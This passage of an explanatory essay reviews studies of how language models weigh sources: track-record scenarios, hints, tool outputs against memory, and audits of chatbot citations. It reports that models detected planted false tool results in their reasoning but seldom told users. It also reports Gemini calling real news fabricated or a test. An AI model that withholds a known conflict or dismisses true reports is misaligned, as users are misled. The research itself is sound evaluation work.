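| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | 2.3, towards later text |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 5.7, towards earlier text |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | 0.2, towards later text |

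All six models almost always identified the better record, but the effect on their choices ranged from nothing to a complete reversal. Mistakes in recognition don't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better record both times, the effect was still 0.7 points.

Recognition was shallower than the table suggests, though. In some scenarios both observers had the same record, so the right answer was that they were equal. Qwen3.5-27B never got this right. GPT-5.4 got it right 83% of the time when both observers had been correct in four of eight reports, but only 4% of the time when both had been correct in seven. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol made almost no mistakes.

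The column for separate evidence compares two messengers who pass on the same original record with two who each pass on a different original record. Models should be more willing to accept the claim in the second case, and all six were. GPT-5.4 did especially well. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2.7 points, a second messenger with the same record added 1.3, and a second original record added 75.0. It almost ignored track records, but it distinguished copied evidence from independent evidence far better than the small open-weight models that Schuster's team tested.

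Results for one kind of evidence may not hold when that evidence is arranged differently. In another set of scenarios, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by only 0.7 points when reports had separate origins instead of a shared one. The scores therefore describe how a model responds in a particular situation, not a fixed weight it gives to the independence of sources.

The order of claims in the text should make no difference, but Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured whichever claim came later, and InternVL3.5-14B, another open-weight model, favoured the earlier claim by 39.4 points. The time of the event should matter, because a report about noon can overturn a trusted record from 10 a.m., but a report about 8 a.m. can't. Changing this time moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 99.8 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 25.3.

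Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these unresolved conflicts, so the effect of exchanging records should not be read as a grade. If both cabinets are equally likely at first, the better observer's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 (seven correct reports for every wrong one). The other observer is right only half the time, which gives a ratio of 1. The odds are therefore 7 to 1 in favour of the cabinet the better observer chose, and a model that picks the likelier cabinet should change its choice whenever the records are exchanged.

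But the scenarios also contain a trusted record of an earlier state. Suppose this record shows the binder in the upper cabinet, and binders stay where they are 95% of the time. Even if the better observer reports that the binder has moved to the lower cabinet, the probability that it has is only 27% (odds of 7 to 19). A model that keeps choosing the upper cabinet would then be right, and GPT-6 Sol's score of 100 would be a sign that it trusts track records too much. The scenarios don't specify how often things move, so neither extreme is clearly wrong. When the researchers added a trusted record of the current state, which does settle the question, all six models were right at least 96% of the time.

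### Hints from sources with a stated reliability

A multiple-choice question with a hint makes it easier to calculate the right response. Suppose there are four options and the hint comes from a source that is right with probability r. If the hint names the correct answer, the chance of seeing it was r. If it names a wrong one, the chance was (1 − r) ÷ 3, assuming that the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. This gives:

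likelihood ratio of the hint = 3r ÷ (1 − r)

A hint that is 90% reliable has a ratio of 27. At 25%, the hint is no better than a random guess, so the ratio is 1 and the model should ignore it. At 0%, the ratio is 0 and the model should rule out the option the hint names.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested how versions of Gemma and Qwen respond to hints when the prompt states how reliable the source is. Both models shifted substantially towards the hinted answer even when the stated reliability was 25% or 0%. They also shifted more at 1% than at 5%. The models gave weight to hints that deserved none, even though they didn't have to work out for themselves whether the source was trustworthy.

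*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Gemma was more selective. It adopted planted wrong answers 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time at 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, GPT-5.4's stayed fairly stable, and Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated reliability about equally often. The two results for Gemma may be compatible, because a hint can make an answer more probable without making it the model's choice. Following a wrong hint from a source described as 90% reliable isn't necessarily a mistake, since that depends partly on how sure the model was of its own answer.

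### What instructions change

If a model has the relevant facts but doesn't use them, telling it to use them might be enough. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question. None of the additions contained new evidence. The table gives the effect of exchanging track records over all 500 scenarios, in percentage points.

| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
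|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule required the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports had independent origins and when the events happened. The model was also not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as independent corroboration, or to decide by text order alone. For the two larger models, the rule increased the effect of track records much more than organising the facts did.

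The smallest model still ignored track records, but the rule increased its response to separate evidence from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The researchers did not try the rule on Qwen3.8-27B. In another test, they gave that model the exact number of correct reports for each observer just before the question, and swapping the records still had no effect.

These results show that the larger models could use track records, but not that their judgements improved. The rule lists past reliability first, so the models may just have been following it, and there was no correct answer to check their judgements against. The rule also made Qwen3.5-27B less sensitive to when events happened, which matters just as much. Even the irrelevant text cut that model's preference for later text from 41.8 to 16.0 points.

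Pradhan and Goley could tell better judgement from general suspicion because they knew which statistics were impossible. Asking models to think critically made no meaningful difference. A checklist naming the exact statistical tests to apply lowered the weight that Claude Opus 4.5 gave to sources with impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered the weight for valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. The researchers call this blanket scepticism. That term seems too strong for Opus, which marked down the impossible statistics about twice as much as the valid ones, and especially for GPT-5.4, where the weight fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones. For Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight model, the checklist increased trust in both kinds. The researchers acknowledge that the checklist was also unrealistic, because its writer had to know the flaw in advance.

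### From test scenarios to browsing

An assistant that browses the web has it easier in some ways than a model answering the SMeL questions or the binder scenarios, and harder in others. It can search again when its only source is poor, and it can tell the user where a figure came from, neither of which those tests allowed. A model forced to pick one of two answers can't express doubt, and if it has no real preference, it may choose on an arbitrary basis, such as which claim came last.

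On the other hand, an assistant reading the web has to estimate a source's reliability itself, because web pages don't list how many of the publisher's last eight reports were true. Any mistake in that estimate adds to the failures in these tests, where models didn't make proper use of reliability information. An assistant may also read dozens of pages for one answer, whereas the SMeL Test never included more than two relevant documents. In a longer task, a model has more chances to forget a warning that it wrote at the start.

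The SMeL task closest to browsing depends on the subject. A search on a well-covered subject usually returns several pages, so a good source can contradict a bad one, and the reasoning models handled that situation well. In a data void, the only page with an answer may be a bad one. That resembles the lone-source task, in which every model did poorly.

Zhang and colleagues partly tested whether their findings depend on the artificial wording by writing 80 of their scenarios in more natural prose. In these, exchanging the records moved Qwen3.8-27B by 0 points, GPT-5.4 by 16.2, Claude Opus 4.7 by 27.8 and GPT-6 Sol by 100. The models ranked in the same order as before, but the researchers had invented these scenarios too. The comparison between models is also uneven, because the open-weight models answered without a reasoning step and the commercial ones ran on their providers' settings.

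A more realistic experiment would have an assistant search a saved copy of the web to answer questions whose correct answers are known. Researchers could swap the publishers' names on two conflicting pages, leave the text unchanged and compare the assistant's final answers, including any caveats. They could also ask it separately which publisher is more reliable. Together, these tests would measure whether the assistant recognises the better source and whether it acts on that knowledge. Researchers could also use the known answers to check whether giving more weight to the better publisher made the assistant more accurate.

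## When a model should believe a tool over its own memory

A model sometimes has to choose between two publishers' claims, but often it has to choose between an outside claim and what it learned in training. A model defers to a tool when it gives the tool's answer even though its memory suggests a different one. Tools would be of little use without deference, since a calculator can't help a model that always uses its own guess. But deference makes the model's answer worse when the tool is wrong and its memory is right.

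### Which one is right more often

Suppose a search tool gives the right answer to 95% of questions of a certain kind, and a model's memory gives it to 70%. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the tool fails no more often on the questions that the model gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 665 | 285 |
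| Tool wrong | 35 | 15 |

Where exactly one of them is right, it is the tool in 285 cases and memory in 35. If the two disagree, the tool is therefore about eight times as likely as memory to be the correct one. In general:

odds for the tool over memory = (tool's accuracy × memory's error rate) ÷ (memory's accuracy × tool's error rate)

If a tool is right 60% of the time, the model's memory is right 94% of the time, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases only the tool is right in 36 and only memory in 376. When just one of them is right, it is therefore about ten times as likely to be memory. In general, the model should believe whichever is right more often.

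Which source the rule favors doesn't depend on whether their errors are independent, although the size of the odds does. In the first example, the tool is right on 250 more questions than memory. However their errors overlap, the questions that only the tool gets right must outnumber those that only memory gets right by 250.

The accuracy rates have to fit the kind of question, because a model's memory of who governs Germany goes out of date, unlike its memory of the first animal to orbit the Earth. The rule also leaves out the details of each case, such as how sure the model is or whether the tool's answer is possible. In the 15 cases where the memory and the tool are both wrong, choosing between them can't help, but another search might.

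### Two earlier studies

A tool's accuracy depends partly on the model that operates it. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked seven models questions on mathematics, science and other subjects twice, once telling them to use only memory and once only tools. The table shows results for four of the models as shares of all questions.

| Model | The two answers differed | Only the tool answer was right | Only the memory answer was right | Neither was right |
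|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

If a model should trust whichever source is right more often when the two conflict, GPT-4o should prefer its tools and QwQ should prefer its memory. QwQ's memory alone was right six times as often as its tools alone. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, but a model can use it incorrectly, and Cheng and colleagues list incorrect tool use among the causes of conflict between tools and memory.

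They then asked the models to settle the conflicts themselves. By the paper's formal definitions, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in about 42% of cases, whichever side was right. It would have done better by always following the tool, which was correct in 73% of the conflicts where exactly one side was right. Warning the models about misinformation lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate only from 14.1% to 13.8%.

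An earlier test, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), measured separately how often models follow a wrong document and how often they keep a wrong answer from memory. Six models answered 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts, each with a document containing the answer, which had sometimes been changed. When memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time, and that year's Claude Opus 31.3%. When the document was right and memory wrong, the six models kept their wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

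The models followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth, or when they had given their own answer a high probability. In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg.

Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction. The model answered each question with and without the document. Software then ranked each answer's probability against the model's usual probabilities in that condition and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy on the test rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model made about a third as many errors from following a wrong document, but four times as many from rejecting a correct one.

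That trade helps in a test with many false documents but probably hurts in ordinary use. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of these questions correctly from memory. If documents were right 95% of the time, the document alone would be right on about 506 of 1,000 questions, and memory alone on about 23. At the error rates in the test, the correction would save about 9 right answers and lose about 60. Wu and colleagues warn that their error rates don't represent normal conditions.

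### Fourteen models and three unreliable tools

Models in *ClashEval* were handed a document, but an assistant with tools can write its own queries and look further if a result seems odd. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in that situation, including versions of Qwen, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. The models used a search engine, a code runner and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that does part of a task and reports back.

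For search, the models answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the results to support a false answer. In one version the false answer was plausible, such as Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, for Germany's current chancellor. A second version used the answer to an unrelated question, so the results named "11" as chancellor. A third used an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave", or an impossible number, such as 54543 for the year 1971.

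In the sub-agent test, the models had to summarise research papers and novels from five-sentence reports. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim to the true ones. One altered report, on the paper that introduced the Transformer (the design behind most language models), described the Transformer as using convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

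The code runner handled 300 math problems, from addition to logarithms. After each program ran, the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor fixed for that problem. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a model repeats a planted false output in its final answer, out of the cases where that output reached it. It includes questions that the model couldn't have answered alone, where relying on the tool is the whole point of having one. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool, which here meant in at least two of three attempts. These are averages over the 14 models:

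| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Search | Invented name or impossible number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code runner | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
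| Code runner | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the sums without a tool, yet gave the planted result on 60.2% of the sums it could solve. Muse Glimmer, which was about as good at arithmetic, did so on only 4.7%. In search, override rates for plausible answers ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

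Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the plausible false answers they received, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The estimates are rough because each question ran only once. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, is 14% to 55%. Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate, but it received the planted answer on only 60% of the questions, so it gave that answer on 36% of all 90. Grok received the planted answer every time and gave it on 49%.

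Errors also carried over into longer tasks. Six models had to find a literary fact, look up its value in a table and use the code runner for a calculation. They were right more than 98% of the time when the tools were accurate, but 20% to 26% of the time when both tools gave plausible errors.

The models rarely told the user that anything was wrong. Of the search and code answers that repeated a planted output, 4.2% contained a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its search answers that repeated one, the figure was 1.5%.

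Yet the models' behaviour suggests that they often detected a problem. Nearly all of them called the code runner more often when its results were false. Two Qwen models exposed their full reasoning. When they answered with a plausible false result from the code runner, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. The smaller model warned the user in none of its 355 such answers, and the larger one in 12 of 173.

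### What accepting a false output proves

Every case in these tests contained a false output, so you can't tell from the override rates whether a model's general policy is bad. In the example with 1,000 questions, a model that always follows the tool has an override rate of 100% but is right 950 times, while one that always follows its memory has a rate of zero and is right 700 times.

To do better than always following the tool, a model has to keep its own answer in some of the 35 cases where only its memory is right, without doing so in too many of the 285 where only the tool is right. If it keeps its answer in half of the 35, it gains about 18 right answers. It loses that gain if it also rejects the tool's answer in 18 of the 285, which is only 6% of them.

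In one of the extra tests, accepting the tool's claim was clearly sensible. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. They adopted 94.7% of the planted claims, with an override rate of 91.9%. But an accurate report raised their accuracy from 40% to 99%. The 40% figure means that some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. If reports are normally as good as the accurate ones, the odds favour the report by more than 100 to 1.

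The search test was also harder than most real searches. The false answer appeared under the addresses of real websites, the researchers removed results that still contained the right answer, and searching again returned results altered in the same way. A model on the real web would more often find something that contradicts a false page. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o followed a false document 58% of the time when it was given alone, and 38% of the time when four related documents were added.

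Even so, some of the plausible errors look like failures. The questions included facts that never change, for which memory can't be out of date, and facts that change quickly. If the models took this into account, they should have given up correct answers less readily on the unchanging facts, but the override rates for the two kinds were almost the same, at 53.9% and 56.1%. All 14 models correctly named Laika from memory as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 without going into orbit.

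Absurd outputs are stronger evidence, because "11" can't be a chancellor, however much a model trusts search engines in general. Some of the 12.6% may have been less absurd, since the answer to one question can happen to suit another. Invented names are less clear-cut, because someone the model hasn't heard of may have taken office since its training ended, while no recent event could explain a year of 54543. That possibility may be why the models accepted invented names more often than unrelated answers.

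The code runner's reversed signs gave the models a similar clue. They adopted 56.3% of the plausible results with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign, so they were doing some checking. A model could also have exposed the fault by printing a known number, such as 1, because the altered output would have shown a different number.

The models' failure to warn users is harder to defend than their wrong answers. A model whose own long multiplication disagrees with a computer's has good reason to prefer the computer's result. It could still mention the mismatch in one sentence so that the user can check. But the figures on reasoning overstate how often the models understood what was wrong, because a remark about rounding or formatting counted as a conflict, and the correct value counted as present even if the model went on to dismiss it.

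The researchers compared three ways of presenting a false claim, giving six models the same content from a tool, in a message from the user, or under a heading that marked it as background.

| Content | From a tool | From the user | As background text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's reports | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

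Models adopted code results 40.2% of the time, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the number. They could evidently work out most of these sums, and did so when a person stated the result. Adoption rates for search results and reports showed no such drop, perhaps because a model can't use calculation to check facts such as who won an election.

However, this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether models trust tools too much, because, as Yang and colleagues caution, the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange unfolded. With the code runner, the prompt included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem, so part of the gap may come from the model following that instruction. Some of the gap is also reasonable, since a program's output is normally more accurate than a figure someone mentions in a message.

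### Rejecting true news

A model can also reject a true report because the events in it happened after the model was trained. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025), he showed it news articles and images, and it replied that they were fabricated. He had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool, according to Storyboard18. Once he did, Gemini looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

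A language model has less excuse than Hume's Indian prince for doubting a report because it describes something unfamiliar. People use the model only after its training data ends, so its memory is a poor guide to the current date, and it should expect reports of events that its training data doesn't cover. Its memory will contain no record of a later event whether or not the event happened, so the missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no reason to doubt a report.

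Similar cases occurred outside Karpathy's conversation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk asked for news from 2026, and Gemini considered in its reasoning whether it was in a test or whether the user wanted predictions. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but took a long time.

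These anecdotes cover one family of models and don't show how common the error is. The suspicion also has some basis, because researchers do test models on invented news. A model that rejected every unfamiliar name would reject "Teslan Fengrave", but it would also reject the name of the next real chancellor. Any method for reducing adoption of false outputs therefore also needs a test with correct outputs, to measure how often the model wrongly rejects them.

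### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues ran that second test for most of their remedies. They first tried three additions to the prompt on six models. In "Compare", they told the model to check the tool's output against its own knowledge and the requirements of the task. In "Verify", they told it to seek independent evidence through a different query or calculation if the output conflicted with these. In "Disclose", they told it to report any conflict to the user and explain its choice. Each cell gives the change in how often models adopted plausible errors, followed by the change in accuracy when the tool's output was correct, both in percentage points.

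| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 / −3.3 | −9.8 / −4.5 | −9.0 / +0.2 |
| Verify | −4.0 / −0.1 | −4.0 / +1.8 | −9.8 / +0.1 |
| Disclose | −2.9 / −0.9 | −1.0 / −1.8 | −1.6 / +0.1 |

On these averages, "compare" would be a poor choice for search. Even if models replaced every false answer they rejected with a right one, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if at least 38% of search outputs were false. But nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models hardly changed. Under this instruction, Qwen received planted answers in only about half of its runs, down from 90%, which suggests that it had begun to search less.

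"Verify" lowered adoption for all three tools with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. It could help more on the real web, because in the experiment a second search returned the same false answer. It didn't help every model, and it had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 mini's searches. Adoption is a poor measure of "disclose", because repeating a false claim is less harmful if the model also tells the user about the conflict.

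Next, the researchers labelled each false search result with a source or a reliability rating and told the models to consider the label. The labels had little effect. The models adopted the false answer 72.2% of the time when the result was labelled Reuters and 71.1% when it was labelled X, compared with 75.4% without labels. The results kept the domains of their original websites, so a label could contradict the address beside it. Adoption was 70.3% for results rated "low" and 74.9% for those rated "high", and it was still 71.5% when the reliability rating was 0.10. Without the instruction to consider them, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect.

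Labels could also have a downside. The experiment put them only on false results, so it couldn't measure how often a mistaken "low" would lead a model to reject a true result.

Further training gave mixed results. The researchers trained three models on search examples using four methods:

- imitation of successful answers based on correct results;
- the same, plus examples in which a model resisted a false result;
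- preference training, with pairs of answers in which the better one resists the false result;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers whether the search results are true or false.

The table again gives the change in adoption, then the change in accuracy with correct results.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
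| Imitation with resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference pairs | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reinforcement | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, and for two of them the change was small enough to be due to chance. A fifth method, which trained Gemma-4-12B to match a teacher model's probabilities, did worst. Accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly. All the training sets were small. The imitation methods used at most 258 examples, all written by a Qwen model, so the results don't rule out that a developer could do better with far more data.

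The last remedy changed the models' internal activity directly. For the code runner, simple classifiers reading that activity could separate false results that a model had accepted from correct ones almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.99. The activity therefore contained a signal that something was wrong even when the models' answers did not reflect it. Pradhan and Goley's classifiers had failed on impossible statistics when the claim appeared among others, but reversed signs and wildly wrong numbers may be easier to detect.

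Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference in the models' activity between false and correct results, then added it to that activity at several strengths as the models wrote their answers. On 100 new sums with false results, a small addition reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of those results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. Its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. At four times that strength, adoption fell to 3%, but Qwen got only 10% of the sums right when the code runner was accurate.

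Lower adoption didn't always mean more right answers, because a model that rejects a false result still has to find the right one. The addition that helped Qwen lowered Gemma-4-31B's adoption from 28% to 25%, but also cut its accuracy with false results from 17% to 7%. Shifting Gemma's activity the opposite way, at twice that strength, left adoption about the same but raised accuracy to 36%.

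## Which sources deployed assistants use

In the experiments on false tool outputs, researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew what each model had received. With a product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the company's search system chooses the pages, and outsiders see only the answer and its links. Auditors ask these assistants questions and grade the answers.

A growing minority of people get news from chatbots. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 13% of US adults said they did, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Pew's figure for 2025 was about one in ten. Many more people see AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) says 60% of Americans report reading them. In a 2025 survey of 48 countries, 7% of people got news from AI assistants each week, as did 15% of those under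 25, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

Readers can check an answer by opening its links, but falling traffic suggests that many stop at the answer. The *Financial Times* has reported a drop of 25% to 30% in readers who arrive from search. Other changes to search may have contributed, and the drop doesn't measure how often people open citations. Some readers may not open the links because they already trust the answer. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

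### Three questions about one answer

An auditor can check whether an answer is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the source is reliable. Headline figures often combine these checks into one score, although an assistant can do well on any two and badly on the third.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the startup's May 2026 audit of four chatbots. When asked "What form of government does the United States have?", Claude cited *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese state tabloid. Even if Claude correctly answered that the country is a federal republic and the article supported that answer, the tabloid is a poor authority on the American constitution. An assistant that relies on it here may also rely on it for a question about Taiwan, where the tabloid is more likely to be wrong.

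An AI system can also cite a good source and still answer falsely. ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair", but the page it cited correctly attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. An answer can also be out of date even if a reliable page supports it, as with UEFA's old count of Real Madrid's titles.

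The answer to the third question depends on the kind of claim, as reliability always does. Asked how long Vladimir Putin has been president, Gemini linked twice to the Kremlin's site and once to a Russian embassy's. The Kremlin's dates are probably right, but the Belgian journalist who graded the answer objected that these sites leave out the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office.

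### Links that don't support the answer

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review, was an early test of whether assistants could find the origin of a quotation. In early 2025, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave extracts from 200 articles by 20 publishers to each of eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task should have been easy, because the researchers chose extracts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. The tools often guessed when they couldn't find the article, and paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. The tools invented some links, and others led to copies on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

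The BBC and EBU study tested AI assistants on ordinary news questions. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, a significant sourcing problem in 31%, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

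The sourcing question was "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?" The 31% therefore reflects whether the sources supported the claims, not whether the sources were reliable, and it includes answers with no links at all. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of 18% for the other three assistants. In one ChatGPT answer about China's exports, many of the numbers appeared on neither of the cited pages. Some of those numbers may have been right, but the Swiss journalist who graded the answer could hardly check them.

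Unusually, each question in the test began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which affected the choice of sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini used one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as evidence. The request may have encouraged this bad mistake. The graders also worked for the publishers concerned, one of which, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. They know the stories well, but they have reason to be strict about errors that could damage their reputations. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between December 2024 and mid-2025.

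In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured how well sources supported the assistants' answers, one statement at a time. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. For each claim they wrote six prompts, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who believed it. Their software entered the prompts into the public websites of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with search switched on, producing 600 conversations per assistant.

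A Llama model then split the answers into single factual statements and compared each with the cited pages. It classified as supported 74% of statements from Qwen Chat, 83% from GPT-4o, 85% from GPT-5 and 86% from Perplexity. The true figures may be higher, because the model received only the five most relevant 500-character passages and could have missed support elsewhere on the page. A Washington University in St. Louis study of Google's AI search summaries found that the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine.

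Counting by statement gives much lower failure rates than counting by answer. If each statement has an 11% chance of lacking support, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements has a 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. The EBU's graders flagged a smaller share of answers because they counted only problems they considered significant.

### The quality of the sources

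Vykopal and colleagues also looked up every cited site in Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates about 8,000 websites. They added their own categories for sites such as government pages and social media, and left unrated sites out of the percentages.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
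| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations that cited disinformation | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

The remaining sources had mixed ratings. As with unsupported statements, the results depend on whether one counts sources, conversations or statements. Only 2.0% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited so many sources that 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources.

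GPT-4o had its highest share of non-credible sources on the war in Ukraine, at 4.6%, compared with 1.3% on health. Together, the four assistants cited disinformation sites about 130 times on the war. Roughly three-quarters of those citations led to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network. The test conditions were favourable, because fact-checkers had written about every claim, and about 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. There would have been fewer good pages to find on newer or more obscure claims.

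GPT-5 switched to a slower reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations, and 0.4% of the sources in those were non-credible, compared with 2.2% in the rest. Reasoning may help an assistant choose sources, but the system selected which conversations got it, so those conversations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. About 15% cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, such as Xinhua or RT. On foreign policy, the share was 35%, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. If all four chatbots answered the same number of foreign policy prompts, Claude and Gemini averaged a little over 20%. Part of the difference between chatbots could come from how many pages they cite, since one that cites 20 has more chances to include a state outlet than one that cites six.

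Other audits give different figures. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers about global conflicts. This is compatible with the 18% in ISD's 2025 audit, which counted only Russian sources in answers about the war in Ukraine. A list of state outlets can also miss their material when other sites republish it. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an RT article republished on an Azerbaijani website in answers to Italian, Spanish and German prompts.

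Citing a state outlet can be appropriate. Xinhua is a good source for what the Chinese government has announced, and an answer that refutes a false story may link to the story. In a later test, when asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. An audit that only counted links could mark that answer down if it linked to those media, even though the reader needed the warning. Forum AI's examples include citations that are harder to defend, such as ChatGPT's use of *Global Times* on the Uighur genocide, but its 35% figure includes every citation of a state outlet, regardless of how the answer used it. A more informative count would separate outlets that an answer relies on as evidence from those whose claims it reports or disputes.

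Like state media, commercial sources can have a stake in the subject, and more than 45% of answers cited one, such as a retailer or a consulting firm. When asked about liberals' views on gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, which sells ammunition. Better answers to the same question used polls by Pew and Gallup.

### Campaign sites posing as local newspapers

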